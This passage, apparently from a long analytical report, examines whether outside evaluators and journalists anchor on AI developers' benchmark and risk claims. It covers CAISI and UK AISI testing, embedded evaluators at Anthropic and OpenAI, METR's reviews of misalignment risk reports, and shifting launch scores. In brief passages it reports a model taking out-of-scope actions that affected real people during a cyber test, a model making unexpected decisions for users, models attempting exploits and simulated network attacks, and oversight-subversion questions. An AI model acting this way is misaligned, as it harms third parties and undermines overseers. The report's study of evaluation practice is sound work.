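| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 46% | 32% |

The two models are about equal on the science questions, and V4 Pro is ahead in mathematics. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests, which DeepSeek's report did not include. CAISI combined nine benchmarks into one rating using a statistical method also used in school testing, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together. By that rating, Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

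CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. The set still reflects CAISI's views about which abilities matter, and a different set could have produced a smaller gap. The results also don't explain why V4 Pro did worse on the last three. DeepSeek may have reported results for the model's strongest subjects. The model may also have seen more material related to the public tests during training, which couldn't have helped it on PortBench because CAISI had kept that test private.

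A second CAISI evaluation had a similar result. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and said its coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at similar token consumption. In July, CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest downloadable model for coding. But on PortBench the model scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and significantly below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI had again reproduced some of the developer's scores first, on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test.

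CAISI used developers' scores to check its setup, much as Epoch AI and Inspect Evals do. This could have made its GPQA Diamond results seem to confirm developers' figures more strongly than they did, but CAISI still reported much worse results elsewhere. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt written by the model's developer, Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### An omitted measure: Kimi K3

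A developer's figures can all be accurate and still leave out an important weakness. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The launch table in the company's *Kimi K3* (2026) had more than 30 rows, three of which used at least some scores from Artificial Analysis. No row showed a hallucination rate, which is how often a model states something false when it doesn't know the answer.

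Artificial Analysis published one the next day. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 answered 46% of them correctly, up from 33% for Moonshot AI's previous model, K2.6. The hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%.

That rate has an unusual definition, which Kili Technology's *Kimi K3's Benchmarks and Hallucinations* explains. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partly or declined to answer. A rate of 51% therefore doesn't mean that half of K3's answers were false. The wrong answers as a share of all questions were:

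K2.6: 0.39 × (100% − 33%) ≈ 26%

K3: 0.51 × (100% − 46%) ≈ 28%

K3 gave only slightly more wrong answers than K2.6. The main change was that partial answers and refusals fell from about 41% of questions to about 26%, and K3 got most of the additional answers right. Artificial Analysis' overall index for the benchmark, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, rose from +6 to +18.

When K3 can't give the right answer, it is still more likely than K2.6 to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer. The same is true of some of its competitors. Kili Technology, which sells evaluation services, gives Claude Fable 5 a hallucination rate of 54.9%.

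Moonshot AI disclosed other weaknesses at launch, including a tendency to make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Its later model card, *Kimi K3*, added several more scores from Artificial Analysis but again no hallucination rate. The company may have left the rate out because it looked bad, or because few launch tables include one. An outsider who reran only the tests in Moonshot AI's table would have missed it.

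### When outsiders found more than the developer had reported

Developers usually have good reason to report the highest score they can get on an ordinary benchmark. On tests of dangerous abilities, however, a high score may bring stricter safeguards or unwelcome attention. A low figure, or none, might then lead outsiders to underestimate the danger.

Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity benchmarks or on safeguards. CAISI found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was probably the most capable downloadable model at such tasks when it came out. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

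UK AISI reached a similar conclusion with its own tests, in which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. That put it four to seven months behind the most capable models, compared with six to ten months for the downloadable models the institute had tested from January to September 2025.

The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, for which Moonshot AI's launch table had no separate cyber benchmark. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the launch, found that K3 performed well below the leading American models and never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. But in one of ten attempts, it completed the 32-step simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish, which would take a human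 expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the institutes gave K3 its initial access. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access.

Neither developer had published a low cyber score that these tests proved wrong. The outside results supplied information missing from the public record, so they are better evidence of what developers leave out than of whether evaluators are swayed by a reassuring score. A stronger test of anchoring would be a case where a developer reported a low score for a dangerous ability and an outside evaluator got a much higher one on the same test.

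The same evaluator can report different scores for the same model. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the exploit-development benchmark ExploitBench in early July, and at 24% two weeks later in a joint assessment with the British institute. Small gaps between a developer's figures and an outsider's may therefore need no special explanation.

### What the cases can tell us about anchoring

An evaluator who publishes a result far from a developer's figure may still have been influenced by it. Suppose a developer reports 80%, and an evaluator first gets 60%, then adjusts the setup in response until the score is 66%. Readers would see a 14-point disagreement, but not that the developer's figure had led the evaluator to raise the result by six points.

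Several of the outside evaluators also had little room to adjust their results. ARC Prize gives every model the same standard harness, CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, and LMArena's voters don't know which model they are judging. These practices may have helped make the gaps visible, since an evaluator free to change the harness after seeing the score might have reduced some of them.

The cases also can't show how often outsiders disagree with developers, because people write about the large gaps. The close agreement on Kimi K3's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example, appeared in a footnote. Moonshot AI reported 67.5%, and the benchmark's official leaderboard gave 67.3% with a different harness.

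Published results can miss disagreements, because some tests are never run and some results may never be released. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to expose its private questions. Other evaluators may have got a low score, assumed their setup was broken and published nothing. If they gave up because the developer's number was higher, the strongest effects of anchoring would be unpublished.

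## How much do pre-release evaluators depend on the developer?

Outside evaluators can usually test a model before release only if the developer invites them. The developer also decides which version they get, how long they have and what they learn about it, and often has some control over what they publish. Evaluators in this position might anchor on the developer's claims. They might also agree with those claims because the developer holds most of the evidence, which is a different problem.

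Evaluators don't need an invitation from the developer to test a model that anyone can download. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, but it could do so only after DeepSeek released the model.

### How developers have arranged access

OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. Outside groups tested GPT-5 for hacking, deception, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone on long tasks. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended and says the outside teams apply their own methods. A team that designs its own test has no developer's score to match, so it has less to anchor on than a team that reruns a published benchmark.

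The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked developers which outsiders had tested their models before release. For its o3 model, OpenAI named the American government institute (now CAISI), its British counterpart, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. These evaluators received early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and the final launch candidates. OpenAI reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it had some control over which results appeared there.

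Evaluators can have very little time to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even AISI's lightest automated tests normally take longer. A tester with only a few days may have to use the developer's results to decide what to test.

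Government testers sometimes get a version of a model that the public doesn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI published these findings first, on 4 August, and Anthropic responded with its own analysis in October.

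METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. It again shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what METR could draw on from an earlier review: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This gave METR much more information than the public had, but Anthropic supplied all of it.

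A pilot in early 2026 relied less on the developers' own arguments because METR could examine the models itself. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

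### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels in January 2026 and matched them to phrases in the code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
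| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its replies and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the internals fully and train the model further.

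Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate factor, ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. An evaluator with more time can design new tests, rerun them and fix faulty ones. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. But deeper access also takes staff time, may delay a release and risks leaking trade secrets.

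More access does not necessarily mean less anchoring, though. Charnock and colleagues want developers to share the results of their internal evaluations, among other information. Those results help an outsider find blind spots and check safety claims, but an evaluator who reads them before running any tests can no longer produce an independent estimate. The levels describe how much evaluators see without specifying when.

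### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would instead see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

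春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six people from METR received almost the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, plus company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

By then, METR had been working with Anthropic's internal data for about two months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

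METR published its findings on 5 November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected and that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

The public saw much less evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing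 which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Embedding made METR less dependent on Anthropic's public claims, but METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whom Brinsa quotes, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently "much more restrictive" than the "employee level" access Altman had said he would grant. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz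 (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but also thought the pilot fell short of Altman's commitment.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models might secretly work against the people who control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
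2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Subversion here means a model undermining the methods people use to align or control it or its successors. Apollo will see selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged. It plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining subjects.

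OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls this kind of right "meta-transparency".

A stricter rule covers conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system missed a week of internal use. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records or if OpenAI formally attested to it. If there were no records and OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions, but could not report what the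 engineer had said.

The rule has sensible justifications. The engineer might be mistaken, and staff may speak more freely if they know a casual remark won't appear in a report. But OpenAI could also keep an embarrassing fact out of the public record without persuading Apollo that it was false. That would restrict evidence rather than anchor Apollo, because Apollo's private view might not change.

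The other three arrangements differ a good deal. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire and that Goodfire declined.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests may have missed.

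Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail:

- Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace.
- OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends.
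- Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.
- Disputes can go up to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

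Transluce will have access to at least one of those internal models, so the last restriction matters a lot for pre-release testing. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, the board's committee will find out, but the public won't learn about it from the report. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

### How a reviewer can take over the developer's starting point

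Unlike an evaluator who runs a benchmark, an evaluator who reviews a risk report starts from a conclusion the developer has already written, along with the reasons for it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misalignment, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, is low. Of the argument's eight main claims, the first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the third is that severe and pervasive misalignment which Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely, and the seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient".

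If a reviewer checks these claims one at a time, as the auditors interviewed by Griffith and colleagues did with management's estimates, the reviewer could miss a danger that fits none of the headings. To assess the seventh claim properly, the reviewer has to put Anthropic's list aside and think of ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

Each of OpenAI's four claims for Apollo is also a reassuring statement for Apollo to confirm or reject. In its own announcement, Apollo rephrases them as open questions, such as "whether training incentivizes subversion". In Mussweiler and colleagues' account of anchoring, people test a value by recalling facts that fit it. That would be a reason to prefer the open questions, though the wording may make no difference to what Apollo finds.

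The starting point matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that the risk is low before reading the developer's tests. The tests would look reassuring 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 70% of the time if it were high. If they do look reassuring, the reviewer should now be about 84% confident:

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.84

Another reviewer who started at 50% would end at only 58% after reading the same tests. Both reviewers used the evidence correctly. But if the first reviewer's 80% came from reading the developer's conclusion, most of that reviewer's final confidence did too.

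Weak evidence is common in this field. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor who doubts a valuation can build another one with accepted methods, but someone who doubts a misalignment argument has few such methods to use.

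### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Three METR reviews of Anthropic's arguments, published between May and November 2026, show how a reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it.

| Date | Subject | What METR used | METR on the level of risk | Where METR differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Automated research, February report | The report, non-public material and METR's own tests | Agreed it was very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
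| 20 October | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Agreed it was low | The report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently |
| 5 November | Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed it was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument left out the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

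METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence outside the report that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report.

METR found that one set of reasons failed but accepted the same conclusion for another set. A sceptic could compare this to the physicists Birge described, who kept looking until their results matched the accepted value. But METR's tests provided evidence that didn't come from Anthropic's argument, and METR told readers what it would have concluded without them. It also published two versions of the review, so readers can see its first judgement. It recommended the original version, which it wrote before taking account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

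METR had less material to work from in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced after they had agreed to do the review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but made no redactions. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions.

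METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But METR thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

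This could be anchoring. Anthropic proposed "low", and METR settled on "low" even though it thought much of the supporting evidence was poor. A reviewer who hadn't seen a proposed answer might have said the risk was unknown. All three reviews also reached the same risk level as Anthropic, as we would expect if the developer's conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed.

But people who anchor through selective recall should find the developer's supporting reasons more convincing, and METR found several of Anthropic's unconvincing. The reason it relied on is closest to the first of Anthropic's eight claims, which is about the models' capabilities. It gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards, which later claims cover. Seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence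 suggested.

Because their reasons differ, Anthropic and METR could agree about the risk from July's models and disagree about the next ones. If the risk is low because a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable successor could pose a high risk. If it's low because training and safeguards work, the conclusion might still hold for the successor.

The word "low" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and METR put it at 1 in 100. Both might call that low, though METR's estimate would be ten times higher. Agreement on such a broad label is weak evidence of anchoring, and also weak evidence that two parties independently reached the same answer.

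On balance, the October review is good evidence that METR didn't simply accept Anthropic's argument. But it can't show whether the word "low" influenced METR's final judgement, because nobody at METR appears to have recorded an estimate before reading Anthropic's.

The November review is stronger evidence that METR will disagree with a developer's preferred verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR thus disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed, not only about the quality of the reasons, and it did so after a much deeper look at the company's data.

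### The dispute over independence

In September, Huo (2026) noted in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that questions remained about the science of evaluation and evaluators' independence. SE Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* shortly after Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors.

Gyges's main objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they evaluate. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants.

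Money is another concern. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its work but accepts tokens, the main product those companies sell. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which got its money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that people expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

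The remaining objections concern size and power. METR told reporters that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also send its outside evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

Some of these points look stronger than others after the events of October and November. A team of six still can't watch a company of thousands, although it can examine one risk argument in detail. The arrangement remains voluntary, as Gyges expected, but Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public, which makes it hard to believe that friendship or fear of losing access keeps it quiet.

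Those pressures could still have a subtler effect. It does a developer fairly little harm when an evaluator calls its evidence inadequate but agrees that the risk is low. A verdict of "high" could delay a release, so an evaluator who wanted to keep its access might criticise the developer's reasons freely but be more careful about the verdict. The May and October reviews fit that pattern, but they are also what we would expect from an evaluator who honestly thought the risk was low. The November finding about the threshold is evidence against the more cynical explanation, though it came with agreement that the risk itself was low.

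Social ties could also increase anchoring, even without a conflict of interest in the usual sense. Evaluators who know and respect a company's researchers have more reason to trust their estimates, and may not notice if they trust them too much. None of the disclosures shows that this happened at METR.

Evaluators mostly complain that they have too little access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is insufficient for three reasons. A dangerous model could already cause harm while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere.

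Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument still seems right. A tester who receives the finished model a week before launch, however independent, can't find out how the company used it in the preceding months.

Gyges's objections and Apollo's argument are compatible, because an evaluator can have too little access and also be too close to the company. Giving the same evaluator more access solves only the first problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of the new access are useful. For its November assessment, for example, METR had the access, but most of the evidence it found most informative never became public, so outsiders have to trust its interpretation.

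### Anchoring or missing information?

Someone who has seen little of the evidence has more reason to give weight to a developer's conclusion. When Anthropic calls a risk low, it is partly summarising records that outsiders can't read, so outsiders have a reason to move toward its view. An embedded evaluator who has read those records has much less reason to, because the conclusion adds little to what they already know. If they move toward "low" anyway, that could be anchoring, even though the same shift could be sensible for an outsider.

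Comparing estimates from three teams could separate anchoring from missing information. Suppose one team reads the files a developer provides, but not the developer's conclusion, and puts the risk at 6%. A second team reads the conclusion first, then the same files, and puts it at 3%. If the developer knew nothing beyond those files, that three-point difference would be anchoring. Now suppose the developer had withheld some files, and a third team reads those as well, without the conclusion, and estimates 10%. The difference between the first and third teams would come from missing information. No evaluator or developer appears to have published such a comparison.

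Embedding evaluators in the company should mean they miss less information, but it might make anchoring worse. An evaluator who works in the company's offices and interviews its researchers hears their interpretation of the evidence as well as the evidence itself. METR did not accept everything it heard. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model sped up their individual work by an average of 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

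That estimate shows how hard it is to separate the two problems in practice. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Outsiders who relied on the public wording could not have known how close the figure was to two, however careful they were about anchoring.

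METR's own figure of about two measures something slightly different. It compares how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks in October 2026 with how fast they improved from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main analysis, which used a score that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

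METR therefore had to choose among many defensible figures after reading a report on whether a similar figure had reached two. Anchoring could have made METR more likely to choose a figure near two. But the main analysis might have led METR there anyway, its staff did not all agree, and METR said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. METR also based part of its judgement on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't repeat the choice.

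## Do journalists take over developers' capability claims?

Reporters covering a launch usually have a few hours, while METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks on their November assessment. A reporter can quote a developer's score as the developer's claim, state it as fact, or use it months later to judge somebody else's result. Quoting it with attribution is ordinary reporting. Stating it as fact hides its source, though the reporter may have good reason to believe it. Neither of these is anchoring in the strict sense, because the reporter isn't judging later evidence.

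### Working to the developer's timetable

Developers often send reporters material before a launch under an embargo, an agreement not to publish until a set time. OpenAI gave Fortune and other outlets a draft of its launch post for GPT-6 Astra and held a press briefing. It planned to publish the post at 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026. Fortune's launch story, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), is time-stamped 2:44 p.m., but most people couldn't open OpenAI's post until about 4 p.m. The story's first readers therefore couldn't easily check it against the post.

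An embargo gives reporters time to read the material and call experts, but they can't get independent test results if outside evaluators haven't had access to the model. Only a limited set of organisations got Astra on the first day. OpenAI showed reporters a video of it in use, which Forlini described as "seamless, albeit staged". Forlini also asked about the US government's review of the model before release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had followed the "standard testing process" but declined to explain what that was.

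A reporter can respond to this by omitting the scores. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gave no benchmark figures and warned that Astra's performance on real work remained to be seen. But it also stated without attribution that the model had "set new marks" on several scientific evaluations.

### OpenAI's changes to the Astra figures

A day after the launch, Fortune reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had been changing its published scores. For the article, Forlini compared the embargoed draft of OpenAI's post with archived copies of the live version. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, was 98.6% in the draft and 99.99% in the live post. The post now gives 99.9%, the figure ARC Prize published.

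ARC Prize's results suggest that the two main figures came from runs at different effort levels. With OpenAI's preferred harness, Astra scored 98.6% at Max effort and 99.9% at High. OpenAI's post describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort", so OpenAI may have started with the Max run and then switched to the best one. OpenAI gave a more general explanation, saying that it always verifies scores before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal.

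The live post had a confusing afternoon. OpenAI published it shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it and put it back. The company first told Fortune that the cause was a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. When the post came back, several of those figures had changed:

| Measure and model | 3 Sept, 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept, evening | Later version |
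|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

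Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics was 9.8 points in the first version, 19.6 points three hours later and 14.6 points the next day, before it returned to 9.8. A reporter who gave the correct figure at the time could have been wrong by the next morning.

Some of the changes made Astra look worse by comparison. Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and OpenAI also raised two Claude models' scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, by 1.5 and 1.9 points. But Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%.

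OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. It said the 11.5% for Sol reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The statement doesn't really explain why Fable 5.1 lost almost ten points in mathematics, though that drop may represent only four problems. The scores of 87.8% and 78% would fit 36 and 32 correct answers on a test of 41 problems.

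Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They told Fortune that a company can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions, and that "it's better for their marketing". They also complained that Astra's system card gave hardly any detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the model version, the harness and the grading often change in the last days before a launch.

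Fortune's reporting doesn't show whether OpenAI reran tests until it got numbers it liked. Most of the changes that made Astra look better didn't last, which is evidence against deliberate inflation. But reporters who filed on time could not have known which version would last.

### How reporters handled Astra's 99.9%

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% and mentioned the harness in a footnote. Sol's score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

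The Next Web later acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and wrote that the comparison "ran widely". Another early story on the site, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, described the ARC-AGI-3 result as "third-party verification of a genuine jump". It quoted ARC Prize's statement that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. Both points were correct, but the story didn't mention that ARC Prize had got the 96% with the more helpful harness.

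Since a clarification on 4 September, Fortune's launch story has given a score for each harness. It reports 66% for the standard harness, not 62.7%. The Next Web found the same figure in a post by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, so reporters also had two versions of the outside result to choose from.

R&D World's same-day coverage was better. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, Buntz (2026) put the lower score first in the headline, followed by the condition for the higher one. ARC Prize had published both results that day, so the deadline alone doesn't explain why other reporters left one out.

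ARC Prize measured the 99.9% score, so reporters who printed it weren't relying on OpenAI's word. They did take OpenAI's choice of which score to report and which model to compare it with. These examples come from only four outlets, so they can't show how common each approach was.

### How reporters handled o3's 25%

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, nobody outside the company had published a FrontierMath score for it. Seven stories from that month treated OpenAI's figure in different ways.

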